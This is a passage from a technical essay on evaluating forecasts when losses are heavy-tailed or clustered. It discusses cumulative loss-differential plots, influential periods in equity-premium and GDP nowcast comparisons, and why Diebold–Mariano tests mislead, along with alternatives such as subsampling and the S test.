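The probabilities for the invented record assumed independent crises, but real crises often cluster because a financial panic or a heatwave lasts more than one period. Suppose crises always come in runs of three, and a run has a 1% chance of starting in any period. Crises still make up about 3% of periods, and expected regret is almost unchanged. But the chance of a 100-period record without any crisis rises from 5% to about 37%, and the chance that A wrongly looks better than B rises from 19% to about 37%. The standard error of A's average regret grows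 from 0.26 to 0.45, so 100 periods with clustered crises estimate that average about as precisely as 33 periods with independent ones.

Statisticians describe clustering with the extremal index θ, which is one divided by the average number of extreme values in a cluster. It is 1 if extremes occur singly and 1/3 if they occur in threes. Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues explain in *Some variations on the extremal index* (2021) that the maximum of n dependent values behaves like the maximum of nθ independent ones. Their real-data example is Bitcoin's daily returns from 2014 to early 2021, where moves of more than about 4% typically appear in clusters.

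Heavy tails can make clustering worse. Buriticá and colleagues consider a series in which each value is φ times the previous one plus random noise. If the noise is normal, θ is 1, so the most extreme values don't cluster. If the noise has tail index κ, then θ = 1 − |φ|^κ. With φ = 0.8, the average cluster contains about 2 extremes at κ = 3 and 3.5 at κ = 1.5. A very large shock keeps the series above the threshold for several periods as it fades. With normal noise, the series only just exceeds a high threshold and drops below it at once.

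Clustering can affect the average more than the maximum. In the theory of Frederiksen and colleagues, it multiplies the average's error by a constant but leaves the rate at which the error shrinks, n^(1/κ−1), unchanged. For the series with φ = 0.8 and κ = 1.5, their formula gives an error about 2.2 times as large as for independent values with the same tail. Because the error shrinks so slowly, offsetting this takes about ten times as many periods, although the average cluster has only 3.5 extremes. After a shock fades below the threshold, it no longer counts as extreme but still adds to the total.

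Estimating θ requires many extremes. *Extreme Value Analysis for Finite, Multivariate and Correlated Systems* (Köhler, Heckens and Guhr, 2026) multiplies the number of extreme values by θ to get the approximate number of independent clusters. It estimates θ from the waiting times between extremes, since clustering produces many short waits and a few long ones. A record with three crises has only two waiting times. If the crises fall in consecutive periods, both waits equal 1 and the formula gives θ = 1, the value for no clustering. With so few crises, the evaluator has to judge from their dates and causes whether they were three separate events or one.

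## Finding the periods that decide a ranking

The same gap in average loss between two forecasters can arise because one was slightly better every week or because it was far better in a single month. To find the decisive periods, an evaluator has to add up the individual loss differentials over time, sort them by size or leave some out.

### Adding up the differences over time

The most common diagnostic is a running total of the loss differentials, plotted against time. For squared errors, with e_C for the comparator's error and e_A for the error of the forecaster under study, the total up to period t is

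$$D_t=\sum_{s=1}^{t}\left(e_{C,s}^2-e_{A,s}^2\right).$$

The line showing the cumulative loss differential rises in each period when the forecaster beat the comparator and falls when it did worse. A steady upward slope means a small, regular advantage, and a flat line means no advantage. A jump marks a period with an unusually large differential. The change in height between any two dates, divided by the number of periods between them, is the average differential over that stretch, so a reader can check how the result would change with a different start or end date.

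Some authors subtract in the opposite order, so readers need to check whether a rising line means better or worse performance. A running total of regret, for example, rises when the aggregator does badly. Suppose the three crises in the invented record fall in periods 20, 55 and 90. A's total regret against B drifts down to −3.8 by period 19 and jumps to +11.2 in period 20. It then drifts down to +4.4, jumps to +19.4, drifts down to +12.6, jumps to +27.6 and ends at +25.6. The plot shows that A does slightly better than B outside the crises and much worse during them.

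The plot shows which periods produced a result, but it can't establish that one forecaster is better, because running totals of pure noise also wander. If two forecasters are equally good and their differentials are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the total is typically about 10 away from zero after 100 periods, and it can seem to follow a trend on the way. With heavy tails, it will also jump by chance. One enormous jump also stretches the plot's scale until smaller ones are no longer visible.

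### Stock returns and the oil shock of 1973–75

Forecasters usually credit the plot to *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Welch and Goyal, 2007). Welch and Goyal examined the equity premium, the return on the US stock market minus the short-term interest rate. Earlier papers had proposed many predictors of it, such as dividends relative to share prices. For each predictor, Welch and Goyal estimated a regression using only the data available at the time, forecast the next year's premium, and compared the squared error with that of the historical average premium.

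Under the study's criteria, a useful predictor had to show a generally rising line that kept rising in recent decades and didn't depend on one short, unusual period. It also had to be statistically significant in the data used to fit the regression. No variable met all these criteria in annual data.

Many of the apparent successes depended on the oil shock. The S&P 500 fell from 108 in October 1973 to 64 in September 1974, then recovered to 95 by June 1975. The ratio of dividends to prices had its best run from 1937 to 1984, and more than half of its gain over those 48 years came from the oil shock. For the ratio of investment to capital, the share was about half. Only one variable had statistically significant results out of sample, meaning on years not used to fit the regression. That variable was the share of equity in companies' new financing, and it too owed its significance to the oil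 shock. It reduced the mean squared error by about 2% over the whole evaluation period but increased it by about 15% over the last 30 years. (These figures include a small adjustment for the number of estimated coefficients.)

Welch and Goyal argue both for and against discounting these years. The years were consecutive and belonged to one unusual event, so they don't count as several independent successes. But nobody knows how to recognise such periods in advance without a model, and a good forecast during a large shock is valuable. Welch and Goyal also wonder whether researchers would have been as comfortable explaining the years away if they had hurt the models instead of helping them, which is a fair question for anyone who wants to drop a period.

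Whether to include the oil shock matters less here, because none of the models beat the historical average over the 30 years after it. Excluding the shock removes the favourable results and makes most models look even worse, so the unfavourable conclusion doesn't depend on it.

Later work mostly supports this scepticism. *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, 2024) tested the original 17 variables and 29 newer ones on data to the end of 2021. More than a third of the newer variables were no longer significant even in sample, and half of the remainder did poorly out of sample. A few still performed reasonably well, but the equity share in new financing was not one of them. In the summary table accompanying Welch, Goyal and Zafirov's *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*,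 both annual versions of this variable do worse than the historical average out of sample. In the version with the stronger in-sample result, the estimated effect shrinks from −8.10 in the first half of the data to −0.15 in the second.

*When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) retested the Welch–Goyal predictors and found that only the dividend-price ratio robustly beat the historical average. That ratio had done worse than the average out of sample in the 2007 paper's annual data, so which predictor beats the average seems to depend on the sample.

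The plots can also support a positive result. *Skewness Dispersion and Stock Market Returns* (2026) introduces a predictor whose cumulative advantage rose steadily from 2005 and slipped slightly in 2022, which is good evidence that a few events didn't produce it. Extreme periods can hide predictability too. According to *Predictability Hidden by Anomalous Observations* (2016), conventional tests fail to detect predictable returns because of less than 4.2% of the observations, some of them from the financial crisis of 2008–10.

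### Sorting periods and leaving them out

A cumulated plot shows when the decisive periods occurred but not how far they moved the relative error that papers usually report. Siliverstovs (2021), in *Gauging the Effect of Influential Observations on Measures of Relative Forecast Accuracy*, proposed a measure for this purpose. The evaluator orders the periods by the absolute size of their loss differential, smallest first, and adds them back one at a time. After each addition, the evaluator recalculates the forecaster's relative error:

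$$R_m=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{m}e_{A,(j)}^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}e_{C,(j)}^2}-1.$$

Here (j) denotes the period with the j-th smallest absolute differential. The last value, which includes every period, is the ordinary relative error. Without sorting, one very large early error would dominate both sums from then on, and later periods would barely change the ratio. A relative error over a moving window avoids that, but the evaluator must choose an arbitrary width, and each value is still an average that hides individual periods.

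The same calculation works for any loss that is never negative. In the invented record, the ordinary periods come first and the crises last.

| Periods included | A's total loss | B's total loss | A relative to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 ordinary periods | 97.0 | 116.4 | −16.7% |
| One crisis added | 137.0 | 141.4 | −3.1% |
| Two crises added | 177.0 | 166.4 | +6.4% |
| All three crises added | 217.0 | 191.4 | +13.4% |

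The table, read from the bottom up, is a leave-k-out check that shows how many periods an evaluator must remove to reverse the ranking. If A's total regret is positive, the evaluator can find this number without trying every combination. They remove the periods with the largest positive regret first and stop when the removed regret exceeds the total. For A, that means removing two crises. Removing an ordinary period would raise A's average regret from 0.256 to 0.261.

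A small k can also mean that the contest was close. For example, two forecasters' totals might differ by 1, with every period's differential either +2 or −2 except for one of +1. Removing a single +2 then reverses the ranking, although no period is extreme. The share of the total absolute differential that comes from the few largest periods distinguishes a close contest from one decided by extreme periods. In the invented record, the top three periods account for 45/64.4, or 70%. With 100 normally distributed differentials centred on zero, the top three would account for about 9%.

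### Euro area GDP from 2006 to 2020

Siliverstovs applied the sorted measure and the cumulated plot to nowcasts of euro area GDP growth for the 59 quarters from the start of 2006 to the third quarter of 2020. A nowcast estimates growth in a quarter that is still in progress or has just ended, before the official figure is published. The most sophisticated model was a dynamic factor model, which extracts a common signal from past GDP and five monthly indicators, including industrial production, exports and a survey of economic sentiment. One simple benchmark predicted the historical mean growth rate, and another, an autoregressive model, predicted growth from its values in the previous two quarters. The table gives the models' mean squared errors.

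| | Historical mean | Dynamic factor model | Autoregressive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 expansion quarters | 0.066 | 0.088 | 0.080 |
| 14 recession quarters | 24.482 | 9.030 | 75.365 |
| All 59 quarters | 5.859 | 2.209 | 17.944 |
| 56 quarters before 2020 | 0.474 | 0.184 | 0.449 |

The factor model's error was 33% higher than the historical mean's in expansions but 62% lower over the full record. Multiplying the averages by the number of quarters shows that the three quarters of 2020 account for about 92% of each model's total squared error and a similar share of the factor model's lead. The second and third quarters of 2020 alone account for more than four-fifths of the total absolute differential.

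Even so, the ranking doesn't depend on 2020. Without that year, the factor model's error is still 61% lower, mainly because of the 2008–09 recession. Dropping all 14 recession quarters reverses the ranking.

The sorted measure moved a good deal in 2020 between the nearly identical figures of 61% and 62%. In the first quarter, the factor model had a squared error of 14.7, against 16.9 for the historical mean. Adding that quarter to the earlier ones cuts the model's relative advantage from 61% to about 42%, even though it won the quarter, because it won by only 13% and the errors were large. The next two quarters restore the advantage. Using both a relative error and a cumulated difference is therefore worthwhile, since a relative error can move against the forecaster that won the period and a cumulated difference never does.

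Including 2020 reverses the ranking of the autoregressive model and the historical mean. Before that year, the autoregressive model's error was 5% lower than that of the historical mean, and with 2020 included, it was about three times as high. Nearly all of the change came from the third quarter, when the model predicted growth of −17.8% and the economy grew by 12.7%. The squared error for that quarter was about 930, out of a total of 1,059 for all 59 quarters. Without that quarter, the autoregressive model is roughly 30% better than the historical mean.

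The disastrous forecast came from coefficients that had just been re-estimated on data that included the second-quarter collapse. The new coefficients implied that a fall in GDP would cause further falls. Leaving the second quarter out of the average would remove that quarter's error but not the much larger error it caused in the next quarter. To find out how a model would have done without an extreme period, an evaluator has to re-estimate it without that period and forecast again.

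Siliverstovs ran this kind of check on the factor model by freezing its coefficients at their values from the end of 2019. With frozen coefficients, the model forecast −3.7% and +2.7% for the second and third quarters of 2020. With updated ones, it forecast −4.8% and +5.1%, which is closer to the actual −11.8% and +12.7%. The shock therefore improved the factor model's later forecasts, although it made the other model's much worse.

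### One quarter in the New York Fed's nowcasts

In a companion study of US GDP, a single quarter reversed the ranking between a factor model and the historical mean. *New York FED Staff Nowcasts and Reality* (Siliverstovs, 2021) examines the model, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York updates every week, from the start of 2002 to the second quarter of 2020. The table gives the model's mean squared error relative to that of the historical mean, at three distances from the first official GDP estimate. A negative figure means the model did better.

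| Weeks before the official estimate | 65 expansion quarters | With the 7 quarters of the 2007–09 recession | With the first 2 quarters of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +71.8% | +16.5% | −5.4% |
| 10 | +28.0% | −30.8% | −81.8% |
| 0 | −2.2% | −54.6% | −68.6% |

At 20 weeks, the historical mean led on the cumulated plot until the second quarter of 2020, when US GDP fell at an annualised rate of 31.7%. That quarter alone put the model ahead. The model's earliest nowcasts for the quarter, from the beginning of March, did not show a severe recession. Squared error magnifies any disagreement between forecasts when a shock is this large, so two forecasts near +2% that were one percentage point apart would have had a differential of about 67. The model's lead at 20 weeks is therefore poor evidence that it predicted the downturn.

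At 10 weeks, the lead means more. By then the model had registered the effect of the lockdowns, and its nowcasts were very close to the eventual figure. The two jumps look alike on a cumulated plot, so an evaluator who finds a decisive period should look at the forecasts themselves before crediting anyone with skill. (Whether a gain in US nowcasts is statistically significant is a separate question, which Iacone and co-authors have tested.)

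The quarter also distorted how accuracy appeared to change as the official estimate approached. Before 2020, the model's average error fell as more data arrived. With 2020 included, the error was lowest 7 to 12 weeks ahead and then rose, because the model's nowcasts for that one quarter moved away from the outcome again.

### Two readings of a lead earned in recessions

*Assessing Nowcast Accuracy of US GDP Growth in Real Time* (Siliverstovs, 2019) covers 107 quarters from 1985 to 2011, 14 of them in recession. A model with 12 monthly indicators had a root mean squared error 22% lower than an autoregressive benchmark's. The reduction was only 3.5% in expansions but 58% in recessions. The recession quarters were 13% of the sample but accounted for about 90% of the model's reduction in total squared error.

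The choice of loss affects this concentration. Siliverstovs also used the logarithmic score to compare versions of the two models that forecast a full probability distribution. On that score, recessions account for only about 54% of the lead.

One reading is that the average overstates the complex model's advantage in normal times. Anyone who sees a reduction of 22% and uses the model in an ordinary quarter should expect a much smaller one. In the euro area, the factor model was worse than the historical mean in expansions, so the average gives the wrong sign for those periods. Siliverstovs calls the practice of reporting only full-period averages "malicious".

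The other reading is that the model helps exactly when forecasts matter. Central banks and governments gain little from a slightly better estimate of ordinary growth but a lot from early warning of a slump. Siliverstovs also notes that the same average understates the complex models' performance in recessions.

The euro area figures support the second reading for anyone who must choose one model. In expansions, the typical error was 0.30 percentage points for the factor model and 0.26 for the historical mean, a difference too small to matter for most purposes. In recessions, it was 3.0 for the factor model and 4.9 for the historical mean. Even without 2020, the factor model's average gain in one recession quarter offset its losses in about 70 expansion quarters. A user would prefer the historical mean only if they expected recessions to be very rare or cared very little about large errors.

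This argument assumes that the advantage will recur in the next recession. The GDP results give that assumption some support, since the factor models gained in 2008–09 and again in 2020. The stock-return predictors' advantage did not recur; they did well in the oil shock and then failed to beat the historical average for three decades. For the euro area, however, the evidence is closer to three episodes than to 14 independent quarters, and the gain during the debt crisis of 2011–13 is barely visible on the plot.

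The more sophisticated model doesn't always do better in crises, either. Siliverstovs' US study compared versions of a five-indicator model with constant and changing volatility. For the earliest forecasts, allowing volatility to change improved the average logarithmic score by 0.30 in expansions but worsened it by 0.48 in recessions. Because the preceding years had been calm, the changing-volatility version forecast a narrow range of outcomes, and growth in late 2008 fell far outside it. Its full-sample average was still better by 0.19, which concealed its weakness in recessions.

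### Reporting results by regime

The obvious response is to report results for expansions and recessions separately, as Siliverstovs does. Readers can then see whether a forecaster's advantage reverses between the two, and can weight the results by how often they expect recessions. This is more informative than dropping the recessions because it still shows their losses.

Results split by regime are hard to act on because economists date recessions afterwards. The US National Bureau of Economic Research announced only in December 2008 that a recession had begun in December 2007. A user who wanted to rely on the historical mean in expansions and the factor model in recessions would not have known which to use during that year. Results by regime describe past performance, but forecasters may not have been able to achieve the combined accuracy of the best model in each regime.

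How recessions are dated can also determine the result. The euro area study counts the third quarter of 2020 as a recession quarter because it belongs to the pandemic, although GDP grew by 12.7%. Classifying quarters by whether the economy was growing would make it an expansion quarter, and that one change would take the factor model from 33% worse than the historical mean in expansions to about 61% better. After the record is split, an extreme period still influences one of the two averages, and more strongly than before because that average covers fewer quarters.

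Dating regimes by outcome also makes forecasters who habitually predict slumps look better than they are, because it selects cases by what happened. A safer approach is to define the regimes with information available before each forecast, such as whether a business survey had fallen below a set level, and to fix the rule before looking at the losses. Such a rule will misclassify some quarters, especially at the start of a sudden recession, but a forecaster could have followed it at the time, so the separate results describe choices a user actually had.

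## Why significance tests fail when losses are heavy-tailed

Evaluators who find a gap between two average losses usually test whether chance could explain it. The standard method is the Diebold–Mariano test, which divides the average loss differential by an estimate of its standard error:

$$t=\frac{\bar d}{\hat\sigma/\sqrt{T}}.$$

d̄ is the average differential over T periods, and σ̂ is the standard deviation of the differentials, which most users adjust for dependence between neighbouring periods. If the two forecasters have the same expected loss, t should follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Values beyond ±1.96 should occur 5% of the time, so an evaluator who sees one rejects the hypothesis of equal expected loss.

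The normal approximation for t comes from a central limit theorem that requires the dependence between differentials to fade over time and their variance to be finite (strictly, the condition is slightly stronger). When the variance is infinite, σ̂ has no fixed value to estimate. Even when the variance is finite, the normal approximation can be poor if the record contains only a few extreme periods. An extreme period in the record tends to make t too small, and t can be much too large when an extreme period could have occurred but didn't.

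### One huge period in the record

A single enormous differential raises the average, but it raises the standard error just as much. Suppose one of T differentials is D and the others are negligible. The average is D/T. The average squared deviation is about D²/T, so the standard deviation is about D/√T. Dividing by √T once more gives a standard error of about D/T, and therefore

$$t\approx\frac{D/T}{(D/\sqrt T)/\sqrt T}=1.$$

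The spike D cancels out of the t-statistic, so t is about 1 whether D is a thousand or a million, and about −1 if D is negative. Iacone, Rossini and Viselli (2024), in *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time*, prove this limit for differentials that also contain ordinary noise. The usual adjustment for dependence makes no difference, because the differentials next to a lone spike are small. The limit applies when D is much larger in magnitude than √T times the standard deviation of the ordinary differentials. With 100 periods, that means much more than ten times the standard deviation.

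Suppose a forecaster beats its comparator by an average of 0.5 over 99 periods, and the differentials have a standard deviation of 1. Then t is about −5, which is strong evidence in the forecaster's favour. If the forecaster wins the next period by 1,000, t shrinks to about −1.06, and the test no longer rejects equality even though the forecaster's average advantage has grown.

The limit on the t-statistic rises slowly with the number of shocks. With k equal shocks spread over a long record, t approaches about √k, so it takes four shocks to get past 1.96, however large they are. Consecutive shocks raise the limit less, because the adjustment for dependence treats them partly as one event.

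In the invented record, A's average regret against B is 0.256 with a standard error of 0.26, so t is about 0.99. Its closeness to 1 is a coincidence. With three crises the limit is 1.76, and t is lower because the crises are only moderately large and the 97 ordinary periods favour A. If A's loss had exceeded B's by 1,500 in each crisis instead of 15, t would be 1.75, and the test would still not reject equality.

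Iacone and colleagues show the same effect in real forecasts of US nominal GDP, which is not adjusted for inflation. They compared the median estimate in the Survey of Professional Forecasters with a benchmark that always predicted zero growth. The benchmark ignores both inflation and long-run growth, so any reasonable test should reject equal accuracy. From 2000 to 2019, the professionals' error was 0.22 times the benchmark's, and t was −7.27. Adding the first three quarters of 2020 improved the ratio to 0.16, because the professionals tracked the pandemic slump and recovery well. Yet t moved to −1.92, and the test no longer rejected equal accuracy because the critical value for a sample of this size is 2.03 in absolute value. The t-statistic stayed above 1 in absolute value because the shock lasted more than one quarter and the 80 earlier quarters still affected the result.

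Applying the test to shorter stretches doesn't solve the problem. The fluctuation test computes the Diebold–Mariano statistic over a moving window, here 30% of the record, and takes the value largest in magnitude. Including 2020 changed that value from −5.83 to −2.49, which is smaller in magnitude than the critical value of 3.01 and so no longer significant.

### Testing the unusual period by itself

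When the date of a shock is known, Iacone and colleagues suggest the S test, which the econometrician Donald Andrews proposed in 2003. The evaluator measures how far the differential in the suspect period lies from the average, squares that distance, and compares it with the squared distances in ordinary periods. If it exceeds 95% of them, the test rejects the hypothesis that the suspect period was like the others. For a shock lasting three quarters, the comparison uses sums over three consecutive quarters. The critical value comes from the ordinary periods, so the test doesn't need the central limit theorem, but it assumes those periods all follow the same distribution.

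For the three quarters of 2020, the S statistic was 7,576, against a critical value of 10.9. A version that corrects for dependence between quarters gave 3,060, against a critical value of 3.6, when the correction used only data from before the shock. When the correction used the whole record, the statistic was 0.21, against a critical value of 1.92, so the result was not significant. The shock had inflated the estimate of normal variation, which also weakens the Diebold–Mariano test.

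David Harvey and co-authors' MAX procedure is for shocks whose date is unknown. The evaluator splits the record into a training stretch and a monitoring stretch, and reports instability if the largest squared differential falls in the monitoring stretch. If nothing has changed, the chance of reporting instability equals the monitoring stretch's share of the record. In the GDP data, that chance was 3 in 83, or 3.6%. The largest value in 2020 was 96.8, compared with a maximum of 6.0 in the earlier quarters.

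The S test and the MAX procedure detect brief shocks that the usual tests miss, but they are poor at detecting lasting differences. Iacone and colleagues simulated records of 80 periods in which one forecaster's information became noisier in the last period only. When the variance of that noise rose eightfold, the S test rejected in 67% of records, the MAX procedure in 61% and the Diebold–Mariano test in 3%. When the variance was instead four times as high in every period, the Diebold–Mariano test rejected in all records and the other two in about 5%, no more often than by chance.

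Unlike the Diebold–Mariano test, the two procedures test whether a period was unusual for this pair of forecasters. The evaluator must look at the differential itself to see which forecaster did better. The procedures also don't detect a crisis that resembles earlier ones. If the crises in the invented record fall in periods 20, 55 and 90, and the last 20 periods are the monitoring stretch, the MAX procedure detects no instability, because the crisis in period 90 is no larger than the previous two.

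Iacone and colleagues recommend excluding short periods of high instability from the evaluation instead of pooling them with the rest, and the version published under the same title in *The Econometrics Journal* (Iacone, Rossini and Viselli, 2026) contains the same advice. Excluding the pandemic does little harm in the GDP example, because the professionals beat the benchmark both before and during it, and exclusion only makes their advantage statistically significant again.

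In other cases, excluding crises can discard the periods that matter most. The 2024 version notes that crises are often more important to forecast well because they carry a greater risk of catastrophic errors. In the invented record, excluding them reverses the ranking of A and B. The test then addresses only expected loss outside crises, a narrower question than most users are asking. An evaluator who follows the advice should report the excluded periods and the size and direction of their loss differentials alongside the test, and should choose those periods regardless of which forecast did better in them.

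### Extremes that mostly fall on one side

The one-shock limit treats the extreme period as a foreign element in an otherwise normal record. Frederiksen and colleagues study differentials that have infinite variance throughout, with a tail index κ between 1 and 2, so that new extremes keep arriving as the record grows. They analyse a slightly simpler statistic, which divides the sum of the differentials by the square root of the sum of their squares:

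$$T_n=\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{n}X_t}{\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{n}X_t^2}}.$$

The largest few values dominate both the numerator and the denominator, so the two grow at the same rate. If the expected differential is zero, the ratio converges to a non-normal distribution. This is the distribution of the quotient of two dependent variables, both derived from stable distributions. Frederiksen and colleagues prove that the usual Diebold–Mariano statistic has the same limit, up to a constant, when each differential is a fraction of the previous one plus noise.

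How much this distorts the test depends mainly on whether one forecaster has more of the extreme losses. Suppose an aggregator has rare, very large losses that its comparator avoids, and the two have equal expected loss. Most records then contain fewer of these large losses than expected, so average regret is usually negative. The standard error is also too small in these records, because the missing losses would have raised the standard deviation. Both errors push t far below zero. When a very large loss does occur, it raises the standard error as well as the average, so it cannot push t equally far above zero.

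A formula in the paper gives the size of this shift for the limiting distribution. When the differentials are independent and 90% of the extremes are positive, the statistic averages −0.6 at κ = 1.5, −1.3 at κ = 1.3 and −4.7 at κ = 1.1, compared with 0 for a normal distribution. If extremes are equally common on both sides, the average is 0 at any κ, because the missing extremes favour neither forecaster.

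Frederiksen and colleagues confirmed the pattern in simulations. They generated 10,000 records for each case with an expected differential of zero, so every rejection was an error. A sound test at the 5% level would reject in 5% of records.

| Tail index κ | Symmetric extremes, 1,000 periods | 90% of extremes on one side, 1,000 periods | 90% of extremes on one side, 100,000 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
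| 1.1 | 4.9% | 71.2% | 70.6% |
| 1.3 | 6.1% | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| 1.5 | 6.8% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| 1.7 | 7.4% | 11.1% | 8.1% |
| 1.9 | 7.6% | 8.0% | 6.0% |

When extremes are symmetric, the test works tolerably well even though the variance is infinite. When they are lopsided and κ is 1.5 or less, the test rejects far too often, and a record a hundred times longer hardly helps. The 71% figure occurs only when the tail is unusually heavy. The won–dollar forecasts described earlier had an estimated index of about 1.5, with about 86% of their extremes on one side. The 16–18% in the third row is therefore a better guide to such data.

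### Critical values from blocks of the record

Since the right critical values depend on κ, on skewness and on clustering, Frederiksen and colleagues take them from the record itself by subsampling:

1. Calculate T_n for the whole record of n periods.
2. Calculate the same statistic for every block of b consecutive periods, including overlapping blocks. They use a block length of 1.5√n, rounded down, which is 47 for a record of 1,000.
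3. Find the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the block statistics.
4. Reject equal expected loss if the statistic for the whole record lies outside that range.

If the expected differential is zero, the statistic has the same limiting distribution in long blocks as in the whole record, whether the variance is finite or infinite. The user doesn't need to know κ or estimate a long-run variance. If the expected differential isn't zero, the whole-record statistic grows faster than the block statistics and eventually falls outside their range. Overall, in simulations with finite variance, subsampling detected real differences about as often as the Diebold–Mariano test.

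Subsampling greatly reduces false rejections, but it can require very long records. With 90% of extremes on one side and κ = 1.5, it rejected a true null in 8% of records with 1,000 periods and 5% of records with 100,000. At κ = 1.1, the rates were 50% and 15%. If each period is a trading day, 100,000 periods is about 400 years.

The method fails on a record as short as the invented one. The blocks are 15 periods long and the crises fall in periods 20, 55 and 90, so no block contains more than one crisis. The statistic is −3.87 for blocks without a crisis and 0.81 for blocks with one, and these become the critical values. The statistic for the whole record is 0.98, so the test rejects equality in B's favour. But three well-separated crises would always produce this result, even if crises were rare enough in the long run for A and B to be equally good.

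The won–dollar data are more suitable, with a record of 6,333 days. Frederiksen and colleagues compared ten methods of forecasting the threshold for bad daily returns. One of the GARCH models was significantly better than each of the other nine methods by the Diebold–Mariano test. By the subsampling test, it was not significantly different from any of the three methods that simply use a moving window of past returns. Against the 500-day window, for example, the Diebold–Mariano statistic was 3.76, above the critical value of 1.96, while the subsampling statistic was 5.23, between its critical values of −2.09 and 6.29.

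Lopsided extremes can't easily explain this disagreement, although Frederiksen and colleagues suggest that they do. The 500-day method had most of the extreme losses, so by the argument above, false rejections should mostly have favoured it, but the Diebold–Mariano test favoured the GARCH model. Persistence is a more likely reason for the wide critical range. A 500-day window adapts slowly, so it can do worse than the GARCH model for months at a time, and 119-day blocks from such stretches have very large test statistics. Either way, a failure to reject doesn't show that the methods are equally good, and the GARCH model had the lower average loss.

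### When the decisive days are rare

Standard tests can also mislead when losses are not heavy-tailed. The clearest example is forecasts of extreme thresholds, where comparisons depend on the few exceedances in the record. Coelho therefore treats the number of exceedances as the effective sample size and shows how the Diebold–Mariano test behaves when that number is small.

Suppose two forecasters each issue a range meant to contain 99% of outcomes, and one range is narrower. The score rewards narrow ranges and penalises misses heavily. Until the first miss, the forecaster with the narrower range is ahead every day by an amount that depends only on the two widths. The standard error reflects only small changes in those widths, so the t-statistic becomes very large. Coelho proves that, in a long record, the probability that the test finds this forecaster significantly better is at least about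 the probability of seeing no miss, whichever forecaster is actually better. When misses are that rare, any test with a guaranteed error rate would hardly ever reject the null hypothesis, so almost all of the t-test's extra rejections are errors.

A few misses are not enough to make the test reliable. In simulations where two forecasters had equal expected scores and gave 99% ranges over 250 periods, the test wrongly favoured the one with narrower ranges in 12.0% of records when outcomes were normal and 18.6% when they had heavier tails, instead of the intended 2.5%. The rate of errors favouring the forecaster with wider ranges never exceeded 2.8%. The rate favouring the one with narrower ranges was above 5% in every design with fewer than 25 expected misses. With heavier tails, it was also above 5% in some designs with as many as 63 expected misses.

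Two standard small-sample corrections changed these rates by at most 1.5 percentage points, because they adjust the variance estimate but don't correct for skewness. A bootstrap version of the test worked much better. It resamples the actual record many times, recalculates t for each sample, and takes its critical values from the resulting lopsided distribution. The bootstrap test wrongly favoured the narrower forecaster at most 3.6% of the time, except in a design with only four expected misses, where the rate was 6.4%. In 250-day windows of the stock-index data, the share of significant results favouring the model that predicted milder losses fell from 73% to 51% with the bootstrap.

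Coelho also gives a method that is valid for any distribution of outcomes, no matter how often the evaluator checks the results. Its error rate was at most 0.1% in the simulations, but a version tuned to the planned record length needs about two to three times as many periods as the Diebold–Mariano test to detect the same difference.

*Evaluating Financial Tail Risk Forecasts* (Bauer, 2025) compares a model that uses the true, heavy-tailed distribution of returns with one that wrongly assumes a normal distribution. For a $1 million portfolio, the correct threshold for the worst 1% of days was a loss of $26,147, but the normal model put it at $22,995. After a year of 251 trading days, the Diebold–Mariano test significantly favoured the true model in 0.9% of simulations and the wrong one in 3.8%.

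When volatility changed over time, as it does in real markets, the wrong-direction rate rose to 10.1%, and correct rejections fell to 0.5%. Ten years of data reduced the wrong-direction rate to 0.8%, but the test found the better model in only 8.6% of simulations. For the worst 10% of days, where exceedances are ten times as common, the test found the better model in 27% of one-year records and 73% of ten-year records, with almost no errors in direction.

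This weakness matters to bank regulators because a bank may gain from understating its risk. Bauer simulated a forecaster who reported the threshold for the worst 2.5% of days as the threshold for the worst 1%. The test detected this in 5% of one-year records and 37% of four-year records. It detected excessive caution more often in one-year records, flagging 14% of those in which the forecaster reported the threshold for the worst 0.5% of days.

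Procedures that build on such tests have the same problem. The model confidence set starts with several models and removes the worst-looking one until the remaining differences are no longer significant. In one of Bauer's simulations, with five models, 251 days and thresholds for the worst 1% of days, it removed the true model 22% of the time and an otherwise identical model that assumed normal shocks only 2% of the time.

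### Too few rejections and too many

The test rejects too rarely in the GDP example and too often in most of the simulations, and extremes explain both results. Extremes in the record inflate the standard error and hide real differences. When they are missing, the standard error is too small and the forecaster exposed to them looks significantly better. The invented example can produce either failure, depending only on how many crises fall in 100 periods. Each period still has a 3% chance of being a crisis, so B is better in the long run.

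| Crises in 100 periods | Probability | t for A's regret against B | Result at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | minus infinity | A significantly better |
| 1 | 15% | −0.3 | No rejection |
| 2 | 23% | 0.5 | No rejection |
| 3 | 23% | 1.0 | No rejection |
| 4 | 17% | 1.4 | No rejection |
| 5 | 10% | 1.7 | No rejection |
| 6 or more | 8% | 2.0 or more | B significantly better |

(With no crisis, all the differentials are −0.2 and their standard deviation is zero. In practice ordinary losses vary a little, and t would be finite but very large.)

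The test correctly favours B in only 8% of records, and favours A in 5%. If the probability of a crisis were about 1.3%, A and B would have equal expected loss, and the test would wrongly reject equality in 27% of records, nearly always in A's favour. With 1,000 periods this rate falls to about 6%, because most records then contain a fair number of crises and the variance is finite. With infinite variance and lopsided extremes, no record length brings the rate down to 5%, because the next disaster can always be much larger than all earlier ones.

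For κ below 1, the largest differential dominates almost every record, and rejections become rare again. The expected differential doesn't exist in this case, so the hypothesis that it equals zero is false, but Frederiksen and colleagues find that the Diebold–Mariano test still rejects it less than 5% of the time when extremes are symmetric. At κ = 0.3 and 10,000 periods, the test rejected in 0.3% of records. The researchers propose multiplying T_n by the average absolute differential, which keeps growing when the mean doesn't exist, and this version rejected in 67% of records. Squared errors of volatility forecasts may have κ below 1.

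A significant result therefore deserves less trust when it favours the forecaster with rare large losses, because the record may contain too few of them. The wrong-sign results in the stock-index windows, described earlier, support this caution. A significant result against that forecaster is harder to obtain by luck, because the large losses that raise the average also raise the standard error.

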